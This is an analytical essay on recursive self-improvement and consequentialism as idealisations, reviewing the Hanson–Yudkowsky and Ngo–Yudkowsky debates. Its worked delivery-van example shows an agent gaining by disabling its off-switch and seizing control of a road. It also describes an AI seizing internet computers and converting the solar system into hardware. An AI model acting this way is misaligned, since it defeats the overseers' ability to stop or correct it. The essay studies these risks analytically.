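# Recursive Self-Improvement and Consequentialism as Abstractions for Real AI Systems

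## What the two concepts mean and how an idealisation can fail

Much of the argument about the risks of advanced artificial intelligence relies on two idealised concepts, recursive self-improvement and consequentialism. Recursive self-improvement (RSI) is a process in which a system's improvements raise its capacity to make further improvements. Consequentialism, in this literature, means choosing actions because of their predicted outcomes. Together they raise the familiar worry that an AI system could become very capable very quickly, and could then pursue its aims in ways that people cannot stop. People disagree about whether either concept describes the systems that companies build. In a long written conversation in 2021, the AI researcher Richard Ngo argued that such abstractions become messier when applied to the real world. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence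 Research Institute and wrote much of the early work on both ideas, answered that good abstractions still apply, with some mess around them.

### Recursive self-improvement

The idea goes back to the British mathematician I. J. Good. His *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965) defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Since designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design even better machines. Good concluded that an "intelligence explosion" would "unquestionably" follow and leave human intelligence far behind. He wrote that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided it is "docile enough" to tell its makers how to keep it under control. Gizmodo reprints this condition, but many quotations omit it.

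The first step is nearly true by definition, since a machine that beats every human at every intellectual task also beats them at machine design. An explosion also requires the process to repeat, so that the first machine builds a second, the second builds a third, and each is better at building machines than the last. Toby Ord (2026) points out in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* that Good assumes this without saying so. The definition doesn't fix how large each improvement is or how long it takes. If the first gain is 10 points on some scale of ability and every later gain is half the one before, each machine still designs a better one, as Good reasoned, but the total gain never passes 20 points.

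Later writers took the term RSI from Yudkowsky. His *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (Yudkowsky, 2001) described a "seed AI", a system designed to understand and improve itself. In his default scenario, a single seed AI becomes superintelligent, and he thought this would most likely happen extremely quickly.

Such improvement is recursive only if the system also gets better at finding improvements. In a 2008 blog post, *Sustained Strong Recursion*, Yudkowsky imagined a friend who buys a bond for $10,000, collects $500 a year and spends it. The friend gains the same $500 every year. If the friend reinvested each payment at the same 5 per cent, the holding would reach about $26,500 after twenty years and would pay about $1,330 a year. An AI system that gets better at playing chess or answering letters, but not at finding improvements, is like the friend who spends the interest.

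Even then, growth need not speed up. In the comments on *Sustained Strong Recursion*, Yudkowsky warned against treating recursion and accelerating growth as the same thing. If a process's output depends on elapsed time, y = F(t), then feeding the output back in makes the growth rate depend on the level already reached, dy/dt = F(y). If F rises steeply, growth accelerates rapidly. If F is flat or has a ceiling, the growth rate never exceeds a fixed limit. His example was the optimising compiler, a program that translates other programs into efficient machine instructions. A programmer can run the compiler on its own code to get a faster compiler, but the faster compiler produces the same translations as the old one, so a second pass gains nothing.

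*Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Yuan and Zhang, 2026) draws a similar distinction, using a scale from the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy. At the lowest level, a program changes its own code without working any better, as some computer viruses do. In weak RSI, a system improves its performance within a fixed method and gets diminishing returns. In strong RSI, the method of improvement itself improves.

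People who say that AI is now improving itself may mean any of three things, and evidence for one is often poor evidence for the others.

The weakest claim is that AI helps to build AI. In one of Ord's examples, an AI system in 2022 found a more efficient algorithm for multiplying matrices, the core arithmetic of neural networks. Such help can have little effect on the overall pace of research. If coding takes a fifth of the time in a research project and AI doubles its speed, the whole project takes a tenth less time.

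A stronger claim is that AI does all the work, including choosing what to try and judging whether it succeeded. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026) surveys 1,250 papers and sorts them partly by who or what checks the improvements. In some systems a person reviews each change. In others an automatic test checks the changes, while people audit the results and decide what to release. In a closed loop no human reviews anything. Nearly all the papers describe systems of the second kind, which improve against a fixed outside standard that they are not allowed to rewrite.

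The third claim is that progress accelerates as a result. Full automation does not guarantee this, because the outcome also depends on how quickly further improvements become harder to find. Progress can also accelerate without automation, for example when a company buys more computers for its research. Ord uses "RSI" for everything from projects where humans do almost all the work to ones where AI does all of it, and from explosive growth to gains that soon taper off. That breadth is reasonable in a mathematical study, but readers of a report of "RSI" in a laboratory cannot tell from the term alone which of the three claims it refers to.

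### Consequentialism

In this report, consequentialism is a claim about how a system works, not the theory in moral philosophy of what makes actions right. The system's aims could be good, bad or trivial.

Yudkowsky's 2001 book-length essay gives the example of a thermostat that steers a house towards 73 degrees Fahrenheit by turning on the air conditioning at 74 and the heating at 72. He called this goal-oriented behaviour. The thermostat makes no predictions. It will keep heating a house with the front door open, because it has no representation of the door or of tomorrow's temperature. He used the term goal-oriented cognition for what later writing calls consequentialism. This requires a representation of the world as it is, a representation of the world as the system "wants" it, and a way of picking the action whose predicted result matches the second representation.

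The standard formal version is expected utility. For an action a with possible outcomes o,

EU(a) = Σ P(o | a) × U(o)

where P(o | a) is the probability of an outcome if the agent takes the action, U(o) is the value of that outcome to the agent, and the sum runs over all the outcomes. The agent takes the action with the highest total.

Suppose an automated van has to deliver fresh food. The motorway offers a 90 per cent chance of arriving on time, worth 10, and a 10 per cent chance of a jam that spoils the load, worth −20. Its expected utility is 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × (−20) = 7. The back road guarantees a slightly late arrival, worth 6, so the van takes the motorway. If a traffic report then raises the chance of a jam to 20 per cent, the motorway's expected utility drops to 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × (−20) = 4, and the van takes the back road. The van's prediction has changed while its values have stayed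 the same. A van that ran on habit would have taken the motorway both times, so a tester would look for this sensitivity to predictions.

Consequentialism does not require a table of numbers inside the machine. Yudkowsky drew a diagram of a choice in which one option scores 23.75 and the alternative 8.94, but cautioned that it resembles an AI's thinking about as much as a flowchart resembles a programmer's mind. He was less cautious in claiming that any real-world AI would use goal-oriented cognition. He argued that a system that always picked the first option alphabetically would take actions that cancel one another out. A related argument, the money pump, holds that a trader could lead an agent with inconsistent preferences through a series of exchanges that is certain to leave it worse off.

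The safety concern follows from the same arithmetic. If the van's operators have a one-half chance of switching it off before it leaves, on a day with a 10 per cent risk of a jam, the expected utility of setting out falls from 7 to 3.5, because food that stays in the cold store is worth 0. Disabling the switch would bring the figure back to 7, and also closing the motorway to all other traffic would raise it to 10. Continued operation and control of the road are instrumental goals, which are worth having because they help achieve another goal. They arise here even though nobody gave the van a desire for survival or power. Yudkowsky's extreme case, which he recalled hearing from the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky, is an AI that is asked to solve the Riemann hypothesis, a famous statement about prime numbers, and turns the solar system into computing hardware to do it.

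The conclusion depends on the van's utility function leaving out what the operators want. If tampering with the switch itself had a value of −5, disabling it would yield 7 − 5 = 2, which is less than 3.5, and the van would leave the switch alone. To disable the switch, the van would also have to know that it exists and have some way to reach it. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) state in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* that resources and continued operation may acquire instrumental value, depending on the system and its constraints, but that this does not mean every capable AI must seek power or resist intervention.

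### How language models are trained

Most of the AI systems at issue today are language models, and their developers do not write an expected-utility calculation into them. A language model is a neural network, a mathematical function with billions or more adjustable numbers. In the first stage of training, the network receives a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every word or fragment of a word that could come next. A training algorithm then adjusts the numbers slightly so that the network would assign a higher probability to the one that did come next. Over trillions of fragments, the network learns grammar, facts and a good deal of reasoning.

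Developers then usually train the model on examples of good answers before applying reinforcement learning, in which the model makes many attempts at a task and a scoring procedure rates them. The scores may come from people, from a second model that imitates people's ratings, or from an automatic check, such as whether a program passes its tests. The algorithm adjusts the network to make attempts like the high-scoring ones more likely. To make an AI agent, developers run the model in a loop in which it observes the state of its files and tools and chooses an action, until the task is done.

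This history does not settle whether the model is a consequentialist. Reinforcement learning favours whatever produced high scores, which could be a process that predicts outcomes and plans for them, a large stock of habits that happened to work in training, or a mixture that varies from task to task. Only tests on the finished model can show which of these it learned.

Self-improvement also looks different from the 2001 picture, in which a seed AI would read and rewrite its own reasoning. A language model's abilities are stored in numerical parameters that researchers can only partly interpret, and the model cannot simply edit a faulty line of thought in them. When it helps improve AI, it mostly does so as an engineer would, by writing training code, producing data or running experiments for a successor.

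### What the ideal gas law has that these concepts lack

An idealisation can be useful even when its assumptions are false. The ideal gas law, PV = nRT, relates the pressure P, volume V and temperature T of n moles of gas through a constant R. Physicists derive it by assuming that the molecules take up no room and do not attract one another. No real gas meets these assumptions, but the law still works when the molecules are far apart, because their size and attraction then hardly matter.

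Engineers measure how far a real gas departs from the ideal gas law with the compressibility factor, Z = PV/nRT, which is exactly 1 for an ideal gas. For air at 27 °C and 1 bar, roughly atmospheric pressure, Z differs from 1 by about 0.01 per cent. At 100 bar it is about 0.99, so the air takes up 1 per cent less room than the law predicts. At 300 bar it is about 1.11, and a diver who relied on the law for a cylinder at that pressure would overestimate the air in it by about a tenth.

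The error changes sign as pressure rises because two effects compete. Attraction between molecules draws a gas together, while the molecules' own volume keeps it apart. In 1873 Johannes van der Waals included both effects in a corrected law, (P + an²/V²)(V − nb) = nRT, where a represents the attraction and b the molecules' volume. For air at this temperature, attraction has the larger effect at moderate pressures, and molecular volume does at high ones. Someone who knew only that real gases deviate from the ideal law could not have told the diver whether to expect more or less air than the law predicts.

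Growth models should be treated the same way. In some models of RSI, capability rises to infinity by a definite date, and Ord doubts that anyone in the field believes this will literally happen. He still defends such models, because a model may apply only within a limited range. For example, animals in a new habitat multiply exponentially until crowding slows them, and an exponential curve describes the early years very well. Similarly, an RSI model that reaches infinity must stop applying before that date, as something outside the model takes over.

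Neither RSI nor consequentialism has a standard measurement that shows when the idealisation will be inaccurate, or a set of known corrections for the error. But the gas law suggests three questions to ask whenever someone applies either concept to a real system.

A concept can be tested only on systems within its domain. Good's argument is about a machine that outdoes every person at every intellectual task, so the modest effects of a coding assistant neither confirm nor refute it. But a defender can protect any concept from refutation by declaring each failure outside its domain afterwards. The author of a claim about AI therefore needs to state its domain before it is tested, just as the range of pressures for gases is settled before anyone takes a reading.

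Whether an idealisation's error is too large depends on the use. A deviation of 1 per cent doesn't matter to a diver, but it matters a great deal to the maker of a precision instrument. An agent that picks a slightly worse option once in a thousand choices is a consequentialist for nearly every purpose. But if rewording a question reverses half of an agent's preferences, the expected-utility formula will be little help in predicting what it does next.

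A forecaster who knows which way an idealisation errs can correct for it, as van der Waals did for gases, but otherwise can only widen the range of the forecast. Yudkowsky pressed Ngo on this in 2021, complaining that we learn very little from talk of messiness unless it also indicates which way the results will shift. If a model's departures from good planning are random, they will tend to blunt its pursuit of any goal over a long task. If they all lean the same way, for instance towards whatever scored well in training, they can add up to a consistent aim that nobody intended.

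## The 2008 Hanson–Yudkowsky debate on self-improving AI

In late 2008, Yudkowsky and Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, argued for weeks on their shared blog about how an AI might improve itself. They debated again in person in June 2011 at the trading firm Jane Street. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects the posts and a transcript of the 2011 debate.

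Yudkowsky claimed that a single AI would at some point far surpass everything else around it within weeks or even hours, a scenario informally called "FOOM". By Yudkowsky's account, Hanson also expected rapid change, with the next great innovation bringing an economy that doubled in size every month. But Hanson doubted that one project could keep such growth to itself.

### Optimisation applied to the optimiser

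Yudkowsky started from a broad notion of optimisation, the ability to hit a small target in a large space of possibilities. Randomly jumbling the parts of a car almost never produces something that travels. Natural selection and human designers both produce arrangements that are just as unlikely to arise by chance.

He then distinguished optimisers from what they produce. On his view, the optimisers behind the history of life and technology hardly changed as they worked. Natural selection produced cats, but cats do not change how natural selection works. Scientific discoveries lead to further discoveries, but the brains that make them have the same basic structure as those of the first farmers. Only a few inventions, such as sexual reproduction and the scientific method, have changed the optimiser itself, and he thought each began a new era.

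An AI that understood its own design and could rewrite it would have no such fixed engine, so Yudkowsky refused to extend past growth curves to it. He was willing to extend them to smaller changes. If the next big invention were a series of drugs that each added five IQ points, he could believe in an economy that doubled every seven years, because the brain's structure would still be in place.

Yudkowsky expected self-improvement either to fizzle out or to grow explosively, and he used the first nuclear reactor to explain why. In a pile of uranium, each splitting atom releases neutrons, which can split other atoms. If k is the average number of new fissions that each fission causes, the reaction dies out when k is below 1 and grows when k is above 1. His November 2008 post *Cascades, Cycles, Insight* puts k at 1.0006 for that reactor, Enrico Fermi's pile in Chicago, with the neutron intensity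 doubling every two minutes. If k had been 0.9994, the reaction would have died out. Yudkowsky's side still uses the comparison, and *The Tale of Chicago Pile-1*, an online supplement to a later book, retells it at length.

The same arithmetic applies to software. An optimising compiler normally gains nothing from a second pass over its own code, but Yudkowsky allowed an exception for a compiler that runs out of time before it has tried every possible speed-up. Suppose the first pass makes it 20 per cent faster. The faster compiler can search further, which raises the total speed-up to 24 per cent, then 24.8, approaching a limit of 25. Each gain is a fifth of the one before, so k is 0.2.

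The comparison shows whether a reaction sustains itself, but not how fast it grows. With k at 1.0006, a reaction needs about 1,155 rounds to double. For neutrons, those rounds took two minutes. If each round were a month-long research project, doubling would take about 96 years.

Commenters under *Hard Takeoff*, Yudkowsky's post of 2 December 2008, pressed him on this. One noted that in the equation for compound growth, dy/dt = my, the rate m can take any value, and no line separates slow from fast. Yudkowsky answered that familiar speeds are a narrow band among all possible ones, so an AI's progress would probably fall outside it. Another commenter replied that people would build the AI and work on it for years, so its progress would at first be tied to human speeds. Yudkowsky's answer is weak against that objection, because progress that starts inside the band has to pass through some of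 it before leaving.

### Chimpanzees and EURISKO

Nobody in 2008 could observe a self-improving AI of this kind, so Yudkowsky looked for evidence in human evolution. Humans and chimpanzees share about 95 per cent of their DNA. The human brain is three times as large as that of a typical primate of our size, and the prefrontal cortex is six times as large. That modest difference led to language, science and cities. Yudkowsky inferred that better brains had not become steadily harder for evolution to find, at least up to the human level. He also saw a hint of a threshold, where a few last changes turn an adequate mind into a far more powerful one. He called this only a light suggestion, since the two lineages separated long enough ago for many adaptations to add up.

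Others have explained the gap between humans and other apes without a threshold in general intelligence. According to *Why our universe has already had its one and only foom*, a LessWrong post, the ancestral ape already had a highly developed brain that lacked only the ability to handle symbols. Adding that ability could produce a jump that would not happen again in a system with no such missing ability. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson* in 2019, Hanson attributed language and culture to several modest improvements in the brain. If he is right, humans became more capable than other apes largely by accumulating and sharing knowledge, which is also how he expected AI to advance.

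Yudkowsky's other case was EURISKO, a program Douglas Lenat built in the 1980s that searched for good designs using heuristics, or rules of thumb. Some of its heuristics proposed new heuristics and could be applied to themselves. For example, it began with a heuristic to investigate extreme cases and moved on to one to investigate cases close to the extremes. Lenat used it to design circuits, as well as fleets for the war game Traveller, and it became Traveller champion without ever having played a human. In *Recursion, Magic*, Yudkowsky called EURISKO more recursive, in an important sense, than either evolution or people.

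EURISKO then stalled. Its improvements set off too few further improvements, even though Lenat helped prune the heuristics. Yudkowsky thought EURISKO lacked insight, the abstract knowledge that lets a person skip most of a search. Its changes to itself came from blind variation or simple rules. Lenat concluded that the program knew too little about the world, and he turned to Cyc, an enormous database of facts that people enter by hand. Hanson agreed with Lenat. One stalled program cannot settle which of them was right, but it shows that a system can have full access to its own rules and still stop improving.

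### When self-improvement was supposed to take over

In his 2008 posts, Yudkowsky expected human programmers to improve an early AI through ordinary research, with little help from the AI itself. In *Hard Takeoff*, he predicted that "the real FOOM" would come once the system was smart enough to do AI theory as human researchers do. The AI would need to be able to rewrite *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, the standard university textbook, and not just edit its own source code. He guessed that this would happen at about the time the AI's design approached human level in general, but warned that the guess was untrustworthy.

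He did allow that the process could start earlier. The AI might reach that point through a cascade that began at a more primitive level. Or a system that was already improving slowly might take over poorly defended computers across the internet. With 10,000 times the hardware, it might work only ten times faster, but that could be enough to push it past the critical point.

The modest effects of a coding assistant therefore count no more against this argument than against Good's. The prediction is also hard to check because Yudkowsky offered only qualitative forecasts. He thought that jumps and bottlenecks would make the course of a takeoff impossible to calculate.

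### Hanson's objection and forecast

Hanson opened the exchange with an imaginary company, UberTool, which would use its tools to improve its tools in private until it could dominate most industries. He asked what would persuade an investor that the plan had even a tiny chance. The nearest real case he knew was Douglas Engelbart, who proposed in 1962 to use computers to build ever better computer tools. In 1968 Engelbart's team showed the public a mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. By the early 1970s he had lost most of his funding, and the team dispersed. Hanson's explanation was that a good tool needs thousands of small insights as well as a few large ones, and that the small ones usually accumulate across a big community of builders and users. Yudkowsky replied that a mouse gives its user perhaps a 10 per cent advantage on some problems and does not design better mice, so k, the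 average number of further improvements each improvement triggers, stays below 1.

This disagreement stemmed from a dispute about method. Hanson used "abstraction" to mean a description that neglects some details to emphasise others. A description of a hammer needs its length and the mass of its head if the aim is to work out how hard it hits, but its texture and colour if the aim is to judge it as a wall ornament. Each description is good for its own purpose, and neither is deeper. For an AI that grows by accumulating knowledge, Hanson chose the abstractions of growth economics, which thousands of researchers had vetted over decades on other systems that grow similarly. He distrusted Yudkowsky's theory of optimisers because it was new and had not been vetted in this way.

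He also tested the theory against history. As he read it, the theory implied that the arrival of human culture was a far bigger jump than farming or industry, but in his data on growth rates the three jumps were of similar size. The theory also seemed to imply that writing led to the rise of farming, although few people could write at the time and what they wrote did little to help grow crops.

Yudkowsky (2008), in *Whence Your Abstractions?*, answered that someone has to decide which things belong together before comparing them. He argued that using one word for human brains, farming, industry and self-improving AI nearly settles the argument in advance. We can predict that Socrates will die after drinking hemlock because other people who drank it died, or because we know what the poison does to nerves and muscles. The second method would work even if nobody had ever seen a person drink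 it. Yudkowsky thought that we have to reason about causes first to know which similarities matter. As an example, he used Hanson's claim that a hammer's volume and mass determine how hard it is to carry. A ten-foot pin has little of either but is very awkward to carry.

Hanson replied that his categories came from a body of research and were not an arbitrary list of events. A reader added that "optimisation process" is as broad a category as the one Yudkowsky complained about.

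Both men accepted that a theory can fail outside its range. Yudkowsky compared using past growth trends to extrapolating a gas law past the point where the gas becomes a black hole. The comparison is a fair warning about growth economics, but it does not support his own theory, which nobody had tested in the new range either.

Hanson's method led him to expect that AI systems, their owners and the surrounding economy would improve together, with no single system able to do all the work. New technologies usually start with many designs and then settle on a few, which makes parts and improvements easier to share. He expected most of a system's power to come from its hardware and its accumulated content, meaning knowledge and skills. He also thought the first machine intelligences were slightly more likely to be emulations, computer copies of scanned human brains, than programs written by hand.

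### How the predictions turned out

*Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, a long 2023 analysis on LessWrong, searched the debate for predictions that later events could test and examined seven disagreements.

| Question | Yudkowsky | Hanson | Verdict in 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is Cyc a promising route to AI? | No | Yes | Yudkowsky |
| Which comes first, AI or brain emulation? | AI | Emulation, by a small margin | Yudkowsky, weakly |
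| Can AI systems easily share what they have learned? | No | Yes, as designs converge | Hanson |
| Do improvements in one project help others? | Rarely | Yes | Hanson |
| Does progress depend more on algorithms or on computing power? | Algorithms | Computing power | Hanson |
| Does AI need the knowledge that civilisation has built up? | Little of it | A great deal | Unclear |
| Will simple designs work across many fields? | Perhaps yes | Perhaps no | Too vague to call |

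Overall, it put Hanson a little ahead.

The verdict on computing power is the most secure. Yudkowsky had guessed that a desktop computer from 2008, or perhaps even 1996, could run a mind about as smart as a human's. AlexNet, the image-recognition network that set off the deep learning boom in 2012, succeeded largely because its makers ran it on graphics chips, which let them make it much bigger. From 2012 to 2020, the computing power used to train models doubled about every six months. A commenter objected that newer models often match older ones ten times their size. Better algorithms did produce that gain, but even the 2023 projects that tried to limit their computing power used machines that would have outperformed any supercomputer of 2008.

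I would not be as confident as the analysis about sharing.

The evidence on whether AI systems can trade what they have learned is mixed. The analysis cited networks that developers adapt to new uses, and related image generators that can be merged by averaging their weights. Commenters answered that separately trained language models cannot be combined this way, and that developers mostly train new systems from scratch. According to the analysis, no AI was yet enough of an agent to exchange anything on its own behalf. That has changed, and AI agents now work in teams and exchange text and code. Their internal representations remain about as hard to trade as Yudkowsky expected, but ordinary language has turned out to serve much of the same purpose.

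Later events favour Hanson's view of how improvements spread. Several companies now sell models of broadly similar ability, and no project has moved far ahead of the rest.

On the question of human knowledge, Yudkowsky could point to AlphaGo Zero, a 2017 program that learned Go without studying any human games and surpassed all human players. Hanson called this very weak evidence, since his view had always allowed narrow tools to progress quickly without much content. GPT-4 and similar language models, which are far more general, learned from a large share of everything people have written. Since 2023, models have proved mathematical results that no person had proved, so one commenter's remark that such systems mostly imitated experts and did not produce new knowledge is out of date. They still begin from human text, as Hanson's view would suggest, but they have not been limited to what it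 contains.

Hanson also did badly on a question outside the seven. In 2019 he told AI Impacts that human-level AI was probably at least a century away, and that intelligence depended mainly on having many tools, none of them fully general. *RSI Is the New AGI* reports that by 2026 OpenAI was writing of "early signs of recursive self-improvement" in its systems, although sceptics replied that human engineers still directed the work. Meanwhile, brain emulation had advanced so little that, as *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* noted, another researcher, Paul Christiano, took over the case for gradual change and made it without emulations.

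General systems came from fairly simple networks trained with a great deal of text and computing power, which neither Hanson nor Yudkowsky had forecast. Hanson had stressed content and hardware but expected a collection of specialised tools. Yudkowsky had expected generality, but thought it would come from a few deep insights, perhaps ten or fewer.

The analysis concluded that people should not rely heavily on abstractions that have not yet made good predictions. Its results support a narrower version of that conclusion. Hanson's economics made good predictions about standardisation and the spread of improvements, which economists have studied in many industries, but it did not help predict how soon general AI would come or how general it would be. None of the seven questions tests the central claim, because in 2023 no AI could do AI theory at the level Yudkowsky had specified.

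### The case for the defence

Yudkowsky has argued that events went further in his direction than he had predicted. After AlphaGo Zero, he wrote that "reality held a more extreme position than I did" on the spectrum between him and Hanson. In two years, Go programs had gone from never coming close to beating a professional to far surpassing every human player, without any program rewriting itself. In his 2021 conversation with Ngo, he said much the same about GPT-3 and admitted that he had not expected AI to get so far without self-improvement. He recalled telling Hanson that a single general design could work across many fields, but *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* found no clear statement of that argument in the debate.

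These examples support Yudkowsky's view of how fast AI can overtake human skill. They are weaker evidence for recursive self-improvement, because they show rapid progress without it.

*Why all the fuss about recursive self-improvement?*, a June 2022 post by Nate Soares and Rob Bensinger, addressed this difficulty. Soares worked with Yudkowsky at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). He and Bensinger wrote that the earlier emphasis on self-improvement was a response to opponents who held that machines could never far exceed people, or that growth would carry on as usual even after they did. Self-improvement was a cautious way to argue against them that a sufficiently smart AI would rapidly leave humans behind. Soares and Bensinger conceded that MIRI had been slow to see how far deep learning might go, and that people might "fumble their way" to very powerful AI before it did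 much to improve itself, but they thought neither point damaged the argument.

A later review under the post disputed the history. The Singularity Institute, as MIRI was then called, had said on its website around 2006 that it wanted funds to build a self-improving AI. Self-improvement was therefore the institute's plan as well as a debating point. That route was not the first to succeed, which counts against the institute's forecast of how AI would develop.

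Another commenter objected that Hanson had never denied that AI would eventually improve itself. He had said that other dramatic changes would come first, so their coming first cannot make him more wrong. The same commenter questioned why AI should be especially good at AI research. In 2008 Yudkowsky had compared human programmers to painters without a visual cortex, working pixel by pixel, which suggested that a machine would be far better suited to programming than people are. The systems of 2022 were learning to program with the same styles and tools as humans, and their coding was improving at about the same pace as their other skills. If that continued, AI would speed up research, slightly at first and then more, long before it could take over the work. A defender of the post conceded that Yudkowsky's side had perhaps conflated the threshold for self-improvement with other thresholds,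 such as whatever separated humans from chimpanzees.

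## The 2021 Ngo–Yudkowsky dialogue on abstractions and evidence

In September 2021, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute opened several Discord channels for debates about advanced AI, moderated by Nate Soares. Ngo and Yudkowsky began on 5 September by discussing whether an AI could understand the world much better than people do and still be much less inclined to pursue goals in it. Ngo found this plausible because humans evolved under constant pressure to survive, whereas developers trained language models like GPT-3 mostly to predict text. Yudkowsky answered that the two abilities have too much in common to be separated. He said nobody could train a system to drive red cars very well without also giving it the basic ability to drive blue ones.

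Yudkowsky later asked readers not to summarise him by naming his "main idea" or "key point", because what he stresses depends on where the other person is stuck. He thought Ngo had misread him in this way about RSI.

### A correct argument about the wrong subject

In their third discussion, Ngo argued that Yudkowsky's early writing on RSI relied on one very powerful abstraction, optimisation applied to itself, and paid too little attention to how such abstractions become messier in the real world. He thought Yudkowsky was now doing the same with consequentialism. In his summary, *3rd discussion* (2021), Ngo added that in both cases Yudkowsky had predicted "dramatic jumps" from low to high levels of the property, with little time in between for people to learn and prepare.

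By 2021, half of this charge had proved correct, since deep learning had made AI far more capable without RSI. Nobody knew whether a jump would follow once AI could do AI research by itself, because no system could do that yet.

Yudkowsky agreed that he had made a mistake but described it differently. By his "Law of Earlier Failure", people like to imagine a project failing at its most interesting point, but it usually fails earlier, at one of many boring ones. A start-up may worry about how its app will cope with a million users, then collapse because it cannot hire enough programmers to build the app. Its ideas about serving a million users were not wrong, but it never got far enough to need them. In 2008, Yudkowsky had been looking for the strongest reply to Hanson and had missed a duller way for Hanson to be wrong, which was that developers could get real progress by running a fairly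 simple program on 10,000 specialised chips. He counted that as a way to reach powerful AI without RSI, not as a leak in the idea of RSI.

Ngo thought the difference between a wrong argument about the right subject and a right argument about the wrong subject was mainly semantic. Yudkowsky insisted that we should learn different lessons from them. He is right, though the distinction is less of an excuse than he suggested. Suppose an engineer correctly calculates that a factory's boiler will burst at 20 bar and warns of an explosion, but the owners switch to electric heating. Anyone who installs such a boiler later should still use the calculation. But when deciding how far to trust the engineer's next warning, people should ask whether he checked that the factory would go on using steam.

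Yudkowsky also said he had always meant RSI to explain how a capable AI would become far more capable, not how AI would reach human-level generality. His 2008 posts mostly fit this account, since they describe human programmers doing the early work. But "always" is too strong, because his institute had earlier set out to build a self-improving AI. He was right to call the original argument "unfalsified", but an argument can remain unfalsified because nobody has been able to test it, and the success of deep learning did not support this one.

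Ngo's best reply was that moving from an argument that holds within its domain to a forecast about the world requires an unstated assumption, that nothing else will break the abstraction or make it much less relevant. Someone who is 95 per cent sure of the argument and 60 per cent sure of that assumption should be 57 per cent confident in the conclusion. Ngo added that learning of a coming revolution in AI should lower the 60 per cent, even if nobody knows what the revolution will be. For example, a person who learned in 2008 that one was coming should have become less confident that RSI was the key to understanding advanced AI.

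Yudkowsky accepted the point about the premise and said people should learn to state such things out loud. He thought he had already allowed for surprises by telling people to prepare for a "miracle". Ngo had taken the word to mean a negligibly likely event. When Ngo asked whether the chance of being saved by a miracle was above or below 10 per cent, Yudkowsky said it was below, largely because people were too unprepared to take advantage of one.

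Yudkowsky objected to expecting a particular revolution with particular benefits. He compared this to hoping to win the lottery because the first ball has come up 37. Deep learning shows how he and Ngo could both be right. Someone who knew in 2008 only that a surprise was coming would have been right to lose confidence in the RSI route but wrong to worry less, because the surprise turned out to be a quicker route to powerful AI.

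### Which way messiness pushes

Yudkowsky complained that pointing to messiness does little to help a forecaster unless one also says which way other things will shift. Ngo answered that he thought the direction was predictable, and that it was away from the abstraction. Yudkowsky replied that good abstractions still apply, "just with some messiness around them".

Ngo's answer is about how useful the abstraction will be. Expecting real AI systems to differ from the abstraction doesn't tell a forecaster whether AI will arrive faster or slower than it suggests, or whether AI will be safer or more dangerous.

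His answer works better for consequentialism than for RSI, for a reason that neither of them gave. A perfect expected-utility maximiser is a limiting case, like a frictionless slope in physics. Just as real friction can only slow a sledge down, real systems can only be less consistent than the perfect agent, so the direction of the error is known. Models of RSI have no such limit, and a real process could run either faster or slower than the model. Even for consequentialism, knowing that a system is less consistent doesn't establish that it is less dangerous, since an AI that worked towards a harmful goal on nine days out of ten would still be a threat.

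Yudkowsky also rejected the comparison between the two concepts. He considered consequentialism much simpler and saw little connection between them, except that both belong to one worldview about how minds work. If so, the trouble with RSI is not evidence against consequentialism. But Ngo's comparison was partly about the person using the concepts. Yudkowsky had once relied heavily on an elegant argument while a duller development overtook it, and he granted that if he was wrong about other things, he could plausibly be wrong in a similar way. A single case like this is some evidence about a person's judgement, but weak evidence.

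The two also used the word consequentialism differently. Ngo pointed out that people rarely experience their reluctance to kill as a means to an end, although evolution produced such instincts. Yudkowsky replied that people still have a consequentialist structure but are imperfectly aware of it. In his usage, a mind is consequentialist if it gives different possible futures different weights when it plans, even if it doesn't think about outcomes in words.

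That is reasonable for planning that happens outside awareness. It is less reasonable for a fixed instinct, because a concept that covers every habit with a useful history is very hard to test. The delivery van that took the motorway regardless of the traffic report would then count as a consequentialist too, as long as that habit had once been useful.

### Whether a deep theory must predict something new

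Yudkowsky regarded expected utility, the formal theory behind consequentialism, as a simple and very general truth about minds. Ngo asked what it had successfully predicted. Yudkowsky first cited the Apollo space programme, since creatures that evolution had shaped for life on the savanna also reached the moon. Ngo said he wanted predictions made in advance. Yudkowsky conceded that these are rare. He said the theory's deep predictions tend to coincide with shallow ones that people had already made from common sense.

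Yudkowsky compared the theory to evolutionary psychology, which explains human desires by what helped our ancestors to reproduce. Evolutionary psychology predicts, among other things, that people will enjoy sex. He imagined a critic objecting that everybody already knew this, so it could not count in favour of that theory. Yudkowsky thought the critic had failed to notice how easily people could have had different desires. If evolution had not shaped our minds, we might just as well have wanted to roll down hills.

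Ngo agreed that known facts can support a theory, but he worried that people easily overrate a beautiful theory that fits everything known so far. He gave the example of evolutionary psychology, which many people have applied to things it does not explain. He thought falsifiable predictions were about the only reliable protection against such errors, and was surprised that Yudkowsky did not regret the lack of them.

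In probability theory, a fact supports a theory to the extent that the theory makes it more likely than rival theories do, regardless of when anyone learned the fact. This standard helps Yudkowsky's case for evolutionary psychology but weakens his case for expected utility. His examples for expected utility were that people want some things more than others, think some events more likely than others, and do what they expect to get them the things they want. Suppose expected utility makes such behaviour 99 per cent likely, while a rival theory, that people follow a large stock of rough rules, makes it 95 per cent likely. Seeing the behaviour then raises the odds on expected utility by a factor of only 0.99/0.95, or about 1.04. New examples of the same kind would be just as weak, because the rival theory predicts them too.

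In a better example of his, a regulation stops someone from making money in one way. The theory predicts that they will look for a way around it, whereas someone acting out of habit might stop.

Yudkowsky then asked whether addition and probability were deep theories, and what novel prediction had ever come from probability. Ngo named most applications of the central limit theorem. According to this theorem, the total of many independent random quantities approximately follows a bell-shaped curve, almost regardless of how each one is distributed. It implies, for example, that 10,000 tosses of a fair coin will produce between 4,900 and 5,100 heads about 95 per cent of the time, a narrower range than most people would guess from common sense.

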